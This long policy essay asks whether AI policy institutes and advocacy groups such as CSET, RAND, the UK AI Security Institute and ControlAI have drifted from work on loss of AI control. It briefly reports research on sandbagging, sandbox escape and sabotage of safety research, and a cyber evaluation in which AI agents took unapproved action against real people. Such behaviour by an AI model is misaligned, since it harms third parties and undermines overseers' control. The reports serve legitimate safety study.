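CSET does not publish a budget by subject, so any estimate has to rely on cruder counts. In 2025 it had seven research teams, none of which had loss of control as its main subject. Three covered China's technology, biotechnology and the workforce. Of the year's 16 highlights in its annual report, at least four are mainly about competition with China, and one (about 6%), attendance at a conference on safe and ethical AI, is about safety. But a list of highlights tends to feature hearings and famous speakers, and this one omits the project closest to loss of control.

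That project was the July workshop on automating AI research. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, people may find it much harder to keep up with what the systems are doing. CSET brought experts together to find out where they agreed and what data might settle their disputes, and published a report in January 2026. The annual report calls the topic central among AI insiders but "largely absent from policy conversations".

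That remark matters because the interests of CSET's staff have a large influence on what it studies. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, its agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from gaps that its own staff notice. Policymakers hardly discussed automated AI research and were unlikely to ask for a workshop on it, so the idea probably came from the staff. Toner says most of the staff are more interested in other subjects.

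CSET had done some safety work all along. Toner's profile lists a brief on AI accidents, a study of safety research around the world, and a five-part series on why machine learning systems behave in unintended ways. The first part of the series came out in 2020 or 2021 and the fifth in June 2024. These publications deal mostly with unreliable systems, as Matheny had promised, and much less with systems that resist correction. Because the list comes from the profile of the person at CSET most interested in safety, it overstates safety's share of CSET's work.

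By 2026 Toner's public appearances had moved closer to the topic of loss of control. CSET's *The A.I.s Are Already Out of Control* (2026) describes an interview she gave the *New York Times* that August about AI systems that had hacked, deceived people and coordinated with one another. Journalists chose that subject after a run of real incidents, so the interview is better evidence of what was in the news than of how CSET spent its budget. In September the think tank's website still listed ten research areas, including biotechnology, supply chains and the workforce, and none had loss of control in its name. The list appears on CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, an advertisement for a job leading research on how the government and its allies can use AI effectively.

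Research on loss of control is therefore probably a small share of CSET's work, and probably always has been. A donor who gave only to fund that research would have reason to be disappointed, but not to say that CSET had changed.

CSET's funding may be a better reason to watch for drift in future. CSET says it accepts money only from donors who respect its independence, but a think tank with no dominant donor may have nobody outside it who remembers why it was first funded. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor CSET lists as having given more than $10 million in total, but CSET's 2025 list of gifts doesn't include the foundation under either its old or new name. The list may omit grants that the foundation had paid earlier. The largest donors that year were Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, followed by a group that includes Schmidt. The defence contractor Leidos and the chipmaker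 Nvidia gave smaller sums.

### Catastrophic risk at RAND

The RAND Corporation was advising the American military decades before anyone funded AI safety. By 2023 Matheny was its chief executive. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million that April for research on "potential risks from advanced AI" and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants.

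The RAND case reverses the usual worry, because the newcomer who might change the agenda took catastrophic risk seriously, and the people who valued RAND's older work had grounds to complain. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had served with Matheny in the White House, circulated a plan to license advanced AI systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and stressed that it was not a RAND report. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress. If a former defence official at an AI safety institute had quietly circulated a plan for chip subsidies in the same way, some people would call it an early sign of drift.

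RAND's spokesperson said that strict rules stop any funder from influencing its conclusions, and that analysts can study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. The second point is convincing because RAND is large enough to add a subject without dropping another, which an institute with ten staff can't do. Whoever appointed Matheny could also easily have known his interests, so RAND is probably another case of adaptation.

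At most about 35% of the $15.5 million in grants went to work on loss of control, since about 65% was for biosecurity and "potential risks from advanced AI" also covers misuse and arms races. The grant figures don't show RAND's total spending on loss of control or what it did later. In 2025, Toner said on ChinaTalk that RAND was now researching artificial general intelligence and that she was glad.

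RAND also contributed to the idea of a contest over advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that a group of allied democracies build advanced AI quickly while denying key chips to their rivals. Transformer reports that he credited the strategy to a RAND draft. Nothing links the draft to Open Philanthropy's two grants. But RAND's usual readers want to know how their country can stay ahead, and they will probably ask that when someone warns them about advanced AI.

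### A remit wide enough for everything

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) avoids much of the argument over which AI risks to prioritize by promising to work on nearly all of them. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it as an advocacy group in late 2023. Its statement of purpose, *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, covers "current harms, national security concerns, and emerging risks". Its ten principles include regulating according to risk and "maintaining America's lead". Its funders include Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and both founders, and it accepts no money from companies.

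Carson helped write the mission, so he can hardly have diverted it. The mission is also so broad that almost any AI policy programme would fit it. Suppose ARI cut its spending on loss of control from half its budget one year to a twentieth the next, and moved the difference to child safety and chip exports. Both years would fit the mission statement, so an outsider could not cite it as evidence of drift.

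This honesty has some value. Donors who read the statement know that ARI also works on present harms and competitiveness, and legislators of both parties can find something in it to like. A group that works on subjects voters already care about may also get a better hearing when it raises a less familiar one. But the statement doesn't mention loss of control, which falls under the broader category of "emerging risks", and it gives no breakdown of ARI's money or staff time across the three areas. Coefficient Giving may well know the figures. Other donors who care mainly about loss of control would have to ask Carson and Gastfriend for them each year.

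## What do the British and American government AI institutes show?

CSET's name included "security" from the start. The AI Safety Institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023 are a harder test, because both governments removed "safety" from the names in 2025. Britain's institute then got a director from an intelligence agency, which is close to the kind of hire that worries people in the field.

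### The British remit

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the Institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It lists four areas that early tests would probably cover. One is dual-use capabilities, meaning skills such as hacking or chemistry that could help criminals and terrorists as well as legitimate users. Another is harm to society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The other two are how easily people could break a system's safeguards, and signs of loss of control, such as a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

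The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said the institute would examine the same range of risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. Its remit therefore covered misuse and present harms as well as loss of control. Competitiveness appeared mainly as a hope that safer AI would spread faster in Britain.

The UK government's position on bias was less settled than this suggests. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, written for the summit where the Institute was launched, had already said that other international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with bias and discrimination. But that paper explained the agenda of a two-day meeting, not the work of a permanent body.

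### What the minister changed

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that he was renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because other programmes in his department covered them. He also launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing AI models from any country.

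Kyle said that the Institute's work "won't change", according to the technology news site eWeek. In the UK Parliament written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the name reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

That is wrong as a description of the founding remit, since biased outputs and discrimination were part of one of the four areas. It describes the Institute's work up to then more accurately. Judging by titles and summaries, none of the 25 posts on its blog before the renaming was mainly about bias, so the minister may have cut work that was in the remit but had mostly not been done.

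People who worry about senior recruits expect loss of control to give way to other priorities, but here the Institute kept its focus on loss of control and dropped a present harm. Kyle ended his letter by warning that future risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. He also kept some present harms on the Institute's agenda, naming fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes it would study. The Institute was therefore moving from unfair treatment by AI systems towards crimes that people commit with AI.

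Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, had a different concern. She noted the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. An institute could have this problem even if it kept all its research on loss of control.

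Politics explains the renaming better than staffing does. According to eWeek, the Labour government had turned towards economic growth and had just declined to sign a global AI pledge at a summit in Paris, where the American vice-president attacked European regulation. The government denied that it was following Washington. An elected politician made the decision, and there is no public sign that a recruit inside the Institute pressed for it.

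### A director from GCHQ

Adam Beaumont became interim director in autumn 2025, at least six months after the renaming. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to his official UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*, his work there included understanding AI threats and speeding up the responsible adoption of AI.

He replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who had been promoted within the department. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step towards security and defence "and away from safety".

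Hersey's reading can be checked against what the Institute went on to publish. The table sorts the posts on the AI Security Institute's blog by their titles and summaries:

| Period | Posts | Mainly about loss of control | Mainly about cyberattacks or cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to the renaming | 25 | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Renaming to September 2025 | 18 | 4 (22%) | 0 |
| Under Beaumont, October 2025 to July 2026 | 45 | 10 (22%) | 9 (20%) |

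This count is crude because it includes partnership announcements, and another reader might classify a few posts differently. Still, the share of posts on loss of control rose after the renaming and did not drop under Beaumont.

Some of the research published in his first months must have begun under Ilott. But five of the ten posts on loss of control date from March 2026 or later, so their research is less likely to have begun under Ilott. They include a test of whether AI agents can break out of the sealed computer environments where researchers run them, a study of whether models would sabotage safety research, and a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. In February the Institute also announced grants to 60 projects on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), from a fund that had reached £27 million with help from outside partners.

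In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) listed among the year's achievements a test for early signs of self-replication and work on "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test. The self-replication test predates his arrival, so the list is better evidence of what he was willing to praise than of what he started. He also wrote that the Institute had shifted to a "more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's claim about what it had always done.

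The growth in cyber research fits a director from GCHQ, but AI models were also getting better at hacking. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes models that could quickly complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Almost any director would have wanted to test Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company had held back from the public because of its hacking ability. In April 2026 the Institute was the only government organization outside the United States with access to it.

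Cyber tests can also lead to research on loss of control. Later in 2026 the Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unapproved action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. Its researchers then investigated why one of the models had behaved that way.

This evidence has gaps. According to the New York Times, the Institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. If Beaumont moved staff onto secret projects for the intelligence services, the blog would not show it. There also seems to be no public breakdown of the Institute's £66 million in annual funding by type of risk.

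The AI Security Institute's stated research areas are at least consistent with the count. In 2026 its website listed seven examples, including alignment, control and autonomy. In October 2026 it was still advertising a job in its alignment team.

Beaumont may have had little room to change things. He was interim director for less than a year, barely long enough for one round of hiring. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had led teams at leading AI companies, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Ian Hogarth had chaired the organization since before it became an institute. By contrast, a head of policy at a ten-person institute would have far fewer committed colleagues to argue with. It is also unclear whether Beaumont gave loss of control low priority. People inferred that from his career, and his public statements neither confirm it nor rule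 it out.

### After Beaumont

In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and entrepreneur who had helped to set up the Institute, became director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Nate Burnikell joined the leadership as chief strategy officer. The UK government's *Nate Burnikell* lists his earlier roles as head of safety in the taskforce that became the Institute and, later, a leader of the Institute's research. In September Leung stepped back for personal reasons to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

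At the end of November the two men wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The warning may owe as much to a receptive prime minister and faster AI progress as to the change of director. Burnham, who had taken office only in July, asked the Institute to publish the letter. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he quoted it to a parliamentary committee while arguing for an international agreement on AI at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The directors told him that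 AI systems able to improve themselves without people had come much closer in recent months.

### The American institute

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation, as part of a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with "Super Intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI.

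The US centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, was removed within a week of his appointment in April, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms that the centre hired and fired a director within days that month, but does not name the director or give a reason. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since been acting director.

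Burns, a researcher from a company known for its concern about AI risk, joined a government body, and his superiors removed him before he could influence anything. If the reported reason for his removal is correct, the case reverses the usual worry that a recruit will change an organization's priorities. The people who choose the next recruit can still influence those priorities, but Burns can't do so from outside.

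Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that in about April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

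In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, but their account fits the earlier report. Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings that technology companies dislike. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

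The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. That month the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it had not released the framework by September.

This makes it almost impossible to tell whether the centre still works on loss of control. The British blog shows a little of its work, because the two institutes run some tests together. In late 2024 they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American ones. A test like that is useful for research on misuse, and Washington also learns from it how far ahead American models are. But one joint project is very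 little evidence of what else the American staff were doing.

### Recruits or politicians?

Asking what each change followed, as in the four checks, gives a fairly consistent answer:

| Change | Who made the decision | Could a senior recruit explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain drops bias and free speech, February 2025 | The technology secretary | Not Beaumont, who arrived months later |
| Britain publishes more cyber research, 2025–26 | Unclear | Possibly, but AI had also become much better at hacking |
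| Britain warns publicly about loss of control, November 2026 | The directors wrote the letter and the prime minister had it published | Partly |
| America drops "safety" from the name, June 2025 | The Trump administration | Probably not |
| America removes a new director, April 2026 | Reportedly his superiors, over his past employer | No, he was the recruit |
| America stops publishing research, by August 2026 | Unknown | Unclear, since Fall was director for part of that time |

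Beaumont's appointment looks more like a result of the turn to security than its cause. The renaming came first, the American body moved away from safety without a director from GCHQ, and Hersey noted that similar institutes elsewhere were changing in the same direction.

### Why a minister is not a board of trustees

The British case isn't mission drift as defined here, because the person with authority over the Institute's purpose changed it and told Parliament. Kyle played down the change, which made it harder for outsiders to object, but anyone could compare his letter with the 2023 remit and see what had been removed.

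The American case is harder to classify. Elected politicians are entitled to direct a federal agency, and the administration was open about the new names. But nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the informal reporting line or the unexplained end to publication. If the centre has also moved its research away from its founding purpose, that would count as drift, even if the people who ordered the change had the authority to do so.

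Donors give a charity money for a specific purpose, but taxpayers don't fund the two institutes on that basis. They elect governments partly to change what public bodies do, and Britain's institute has already served three prime ministers. If its staff had ignored Kyle's instructions and kept studying bias, they would have been failing at their jobs.

A recruit also has less freedom at a government institute than at a charity. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007 and was presumably used to carrying out ministers' priorities. A former official at a charity answers to a part-time board that may approve most of what it receives, so the official's own preferences could matter much more. So the fact that Beaumont changed little is only mildly reassuring about the head of policy in the earlier example.

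A funder that supplies most of a charity's budget is its closest equivalent to a minister. If that funder loses interest in the risk of losing control of AI, the charity will probably have to shift its priorities too, and nobody is required to report the change to a parliamentary committee.

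## Do organizations run by committed insiders soften their message too?

If the former official in the earlier example talks to legislators mainly about China, the official's own priorities may be the reason. But people who fear loss of control also avoid discussing it in public, so the institute might have sounded much the same with the 25-year-old as head of policy. Blaming the recruit requires knowing how organizations behave when committed insiders run them, and some of those insiders have described this themselves.

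### Gabriel Alfour's case against respectability

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its plan for approaching lawmakers, argued in February 2026 that most policymakers had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, and that AI policy groups were partly to blame. He said these groups assumed lawmakers would be hard to persuade, so they guarded their reputations and kept within the "Overton window", the range of ideas a politician can discuss without seeming extreme. According to Alfour, many experts told ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction or binding regulation, and some recommended discussing "current issues" instead.

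Alfour thinks these experts misjudged which part is difficult. A campaign has to get a lawmaker's attention, explain the situation, persuade the lawmaker to care and find something useful for them to do. He considers persuasion the easiest step, because lawmakers want to stay alive like everyone else. He thinks it is harder to get the meeting and to find a useful action for a politician who has little power alone.

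He calls the cause of the silence "the Spectre", meaning a habit of finding respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction. Someone with technical skills can test AI models, someone interested in policy can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction, and a donor can fund either of them. Each choice is easy to defend and feels professional. This resembles the fear that senior recruits will move an organization away from its purpose by sensible steps, except that here no outsider is involved.

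ControlAI's own history fits the pattern. It began with short campaigns on the 2023 AI safety summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, partly to get its funding started. Once it had raised the money, it turned to a long campaign on extinction. One critic suspected that its staff had never considered deepfakes a great danger and had mainly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the deepfakes campaign was misleading.

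The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly complains that others give the public a watered-down version of what they believe. MIRI's leaders are famously blunt, but according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they treated mass persuasion as a distraction for decades and turned to it only recently. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has toured with a book whose title warns that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and in February 2026 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders.

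Committed people have also kept quiet for reasons other than respectability. Transformer describes a long-standing fear in the field that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the subject helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. Someone who stayed silent for that reason may have been wrong, but was still trying to prevent a catastrophe.

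Alfour doesn't sort the quiet think tanks by who runs them, so we can't tell from his account whether those led by former officials are quieter than the rest.

### ControlAI's results in Parliament

By its own count, the campaign has reached many lawmakers for a small team. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports support from more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers, and briefings since November 2024 for more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, an adviser who gave many of the early briefings, describes an audience split roughly equally among the House of Commons, the House of Lords, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

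*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, breaks down the British total as of 5 May 2026. Of 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of the 650 MPs (7%) had signed. Around three staff worked on the British briefings. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed up. This rate excludes everyone who ignored the invitation, so an average MP would probably be harder to persuade.

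Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They compared the speed of ControlAI's recruitment of parliamentarians with that of eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top. One of the eight, Zero Hour, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year for a climate bill, while ControlAI gained about 94. Among MPs alone, ControlAI gained roughly 35 a year, fewer than the 87 who signed up in a year to the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union. But the People's Pledge had sympathetic newspapers and majority support in the polls, and ControlAI started with neither.

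Three people got a hearing even though they talked about extinction, which is enough to refute the advice Alfour says he received. But none of the eight campaigned on AI, so the comparison can't show that frankness works better than a softer message about AI.

ControlAI, too, chose language that a cautious politician could accept, and the statement lawmakers signed is milder than Alfour's argument would suggest. Signatories first report that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads want the world to make extinction risk a priority, without stating that concern as their own. They then praise specialised AI for boosting growth and warn directly that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". They ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not for a ban.

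It did so as a first step. According to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, after which conversations could turn to prohibition. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill, and adds that bills introduced by individual members rather than the government very rarely become law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the ban, but the government declined. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

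In February, a critic of Alfour's argument doubted that the signatures meant much. The critic counted 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time and searched for public statements by five of them, chosen at random. Only one appeared to have spoken about superintelligence. His speech drew heavily on experiments by Apollo, which tests AI models, although Alfour counts such testing among the respectable alternatives to speaking out. The September letter is a partial answer to the critic, because backing a ban that the government opposes takes more conviction than signing a general statement.

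It is less clear whether the direct approach works on decision-makers. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 documented meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has mostly tested its message on backbenchers and peers. The experts who urged caution may have been thinking of ministers and senior officials, who have more to lose by seeming gullible.

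Talking about extinction has also become easier. In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction in the not too distant future. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) describes more American lawmakers calling for new rules in response, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports similar alarm. Researchers at a leading AI company probably get more attention than a think tank would, and they spoke after a year of very fast progress in AI. A group that avoided the word "extinction" in 2022 may have judged its audience correctly, but it needs a better reason to keep avoiding it now.

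### A letter that named no risk

The best evidence about committed groups comes from someone who runs one. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that the field should put more effort into advocacy. Its author, who leads the French think tank CeSIA, has found that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely in private obscure it in public.

The main example is a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups. Most of the groups had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI. The final text referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" but named none. The groups meant it to open discussions, and worried that senior officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the entire submission. CeSIA's leaders hesitated for two weeks, argued for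 naming the risks, then declined to sign and sent their own submission.

The figure of about ten and the judgement that the groups privately take catastrophic risk seriously both come from the author, who was inside the discussions. The essay doesn't identify the groups, so nobody else can check either point or find out whether a former official urged the caution. Still, the author had little reason to invent a story in which CeSIA nearly signed.

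The letter also left out cyberattacks, which officials are usually happy to discuss. If the groups had drifted towards misuse or competitiveness, they would probably have filled the letter with those subjects. Their absence looks more like fear of giving offence than drift.

CeSIA has also softened its message. When it redesigned its website, someone persuaded the team to remove the page about risks, which made the organization look a little more institutional. The author now considers this a mistake. If CeSIA had hired a former diplomat a month before the redesign, anyone who compared the old and new websites would have suspected the diplomat, perhaps wrongly.

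### Counting submissions to the United Nations

The same essay includes a count for which CeSIA's team searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words. This method misses submissions that describe the same danger differently. A commenter then had an AI model read every submission for loss of control or similar concerns, and found many more. The author replied with a third count, limited to existential risk.

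| Subject | Submissions | How they counted |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 (34%) | Exact word search |
| Biological risk | 32 (2%) | Exact word search |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 (1%) | Exact word search |
| "Takeover" | 1 (0.1%) | Exact word search |
| Loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or similar | 108 (7%) | Claude Sonnet 5 read every submission |
| Extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | About 9 (0.6%) | The author and Claude Opus read 64 submissions that software had tagged "AI pursuing its own goals" |

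The 7% figure is the most useful one for judging what policy groups say about loss of control. The count of nine measures something narrower and may be too low, because the author reread at most 64 of the 108 submissions in the recount. Even in MIRI's submission, the one sentence the commenter quoted refers to systems that developers can't "predict, audit, or correct" and doesn't mention extinction.

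By either count, few submissions raised the subject. The author treats this as a sign of self-censorship, but the count can't establish that. The submissions came from governments, religious bodies, companies and many other organizations, most of which had probably never thought much about existential risk and so had no belief about it to censor. A better test would look only at groups whose staff have signed statements about extinction, and count how many mentioned it to the UN.

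### Starting with what people already fear

Softening a message can also be good politics. Transformer argues for a broad coalition built on concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. A protest in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI drew at most a couple of hundred people, and in a 2025 poll existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, expects Congress to regulate AI and thinks groups with organized voters will shape the result. On this view, loss of control may reach the political agenda only alongside other causes.

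Some experimental evidence supports this. Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial with about 3,500 British adults to see which of eleven harms from AI made people most willing to act after reading about them. Extinction did worst, scoring 14 on an index where environmental damage scored 100. A professional advocate replying to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* pointed out that reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. The advocate guessed that people need to see how a catastrophe would come about.

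This doesn't contradict ControlAI's results. A member of the public reads a short text alone, while an MP who has agreed to a meeting can ask questions for half an hour, so extinction could easily be a good subject for a briefing even if it makes a poor slogan for a march.

But some people with experience of Washington prefer other openings even in private meetings. One of them, also replying to the essay, had never met anyone who had won over a political operator with the full argument from superintelligence to extinction, but had succeeded by describing a terrorist cell that uses AI to make a virus. Legislators already fear nuclear war and pandemics, so this kind of scenario doesn't sound like science fiction to them. The commenter expected the experts who draft the eventual law to include loss of control as long as politicians cared about AI risk in general, but was unsure of this.

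The argument depends mostly on that expectation. A law against AI-designed viruses might require companies to screen DNA orders but do nothing about AI systems that resist shutdown. Other measures would help with both problems. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs, with advice from ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure. A minister could use that power whether the cause was a foreign hacker or an AI system acting on its own. So the policy a group chooses matters more than the subject it opens with, and a group that talks about terrorism while asking for powers to shut AI systems down is still working on loss of control.

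Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer he has the opposite fear, that a popular movement which tries to address everyone's concerns will end up dropping existential risk. His worry about allies resembles the worry about recruits, because partners who joined to stop a data centre have no reason to insist on tests of whether AI systems deceive their developers. The CeSIA essay adds that officials can't defend a recommendation when it becomes inconvenient if nobody told them its purpose.

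I expect the better approach to vary with the audience, but nobody has compared the two on similar legislators. A fair trial would randomly assign offices to hear first about either loss of control or a familiar danger, make the same request of both groups, and compare what the offices had done a year later.

### Looking behind the public message

Advocacy groups, unlike research institutes, do most of their work by talking to lawmakers. A group that talks to them only about deepfakes for three years has spent those years working on deepfakes, whatever its staff believe. Anyone who wants to know whether the group's priorities have drifted or it has only softened its message has to look at what it does out of public view.

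Private strategy papers are a good place to start, provided the group wrote them before anyone complained. A convincing paper would explain why the group is softening its language, which policy this should help win, and when the group will speak more plainly. ControlAI's campaign roughly meets this standard in public. It described the move from a general statement to a prohibition before Sobel introduced his bill, and then made the move. A group is harder to believe if it has spent five years gaining access and has yet to mention loss of control to anyone it has reached.

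Budgets are less informative about advocacy groups than about research institutes, because a salary for "policy engagement" can cover any subject. Meeting notes would be more useful. Suppose the institute's public material is only about national security, and its head of policy holds 40 private meetings a year. If loss of control came up in 30 of them, the public language is probably framing, but if it came up in two, the institute has largely stopped working on the subject. By its leader's account, CeSIA would do well on this test, because it has given private presentations on loss of control at three major international institutions while its website says little about the risk.

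The most telling evidence comes when a conventional aim conflicts with preventing loss of control. A committee chair might offer to pass the institute's clause on chip exports if the institute stops asking for a rule that companies must test whether their models resist shutdown. An institute that uses the language of competition only to get a hearing should be very reluctant to accept. It might still do so, perhaps because the testing rule had no chance of passing, but its staff should then be able to say what they gave up and why. If none of them notices that accepting means giving something up, the institute's priorities have probably changed.

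CeSIA faced a milder conflict of this kind over the joint letter. It gave up the chance to join a coalition of about ten groups so that it could name the risks. But it had also removed its own page on risks, so the same group can pass such a test once and do badly another time. A board would need to see several of these choices before drawing a conclusion.

Committed insiders can also create the conditions for drift without noticing. If the founders remove mentions of loss of control from the website and describe the institute as a national security organization, a former official who joins and works on national security is doing the job they advertised.

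## What have funders done to hold an organization to its purpose?

Even committed founders can let a mission slip, so funders share the job of protecting it. They can choose carefully whom to support, then restrict the grant, limit its length, take a board seat or, as a last resort, sue.

### Choosing whom to fund

A funder that backs people who already share its priorities has less need to enforce those priorities later. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, said in late 2024 that the team had looked for years for right-of-centre policy work that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but only a few projects had met the team's standards.

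A critic in the same discussion suspected that the team hadn't met most of the people who could do such work. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. People who expect a refusal may never apply, which would make suitable candidates seem scarcer than they are.

Muehlhauser's bar measured expected impact on catastrophic risk, and he didn't present it as a guard against drift. It probably helps guard against drift anyway, since a group that cared little about catastrophe would score badly. But a funder assesses an applicant at one moment. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained a $30 million grant to OpenAI partly by saying that OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned with us". Two years later OpenAI, then a nonprofit, created a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees there.

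Selection also covers only the people the funder meets. If a foundation approves the founders of the ten-person institute in January and they hire the former official in June, the foundation has not assessed the person it might worry about. Open Philanthropy dealt with a similar problem when it funded CSET by warning that it would reconsider if the first director left, though it gave more money after he did.

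### Restricting the grant

A restricted grant is money that the recipient may spend only on a stated purpose. The restriction can also matter in law. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the text of a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a gift to a charity creates a charitable trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's "general purposes". Someone may be able to enforce the terms of such a trust in court.

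The order describes a donor who endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic research. Under the gift's terms, the money would go to another Californian medical school if the university failed to meet the conditions. The university accepted the gift but didn't hire anyone qualified, and in 2005 a Californian court let the donor sue. A funder of AI policy work could copy this clause by naming a second institute to receive any unspent money.

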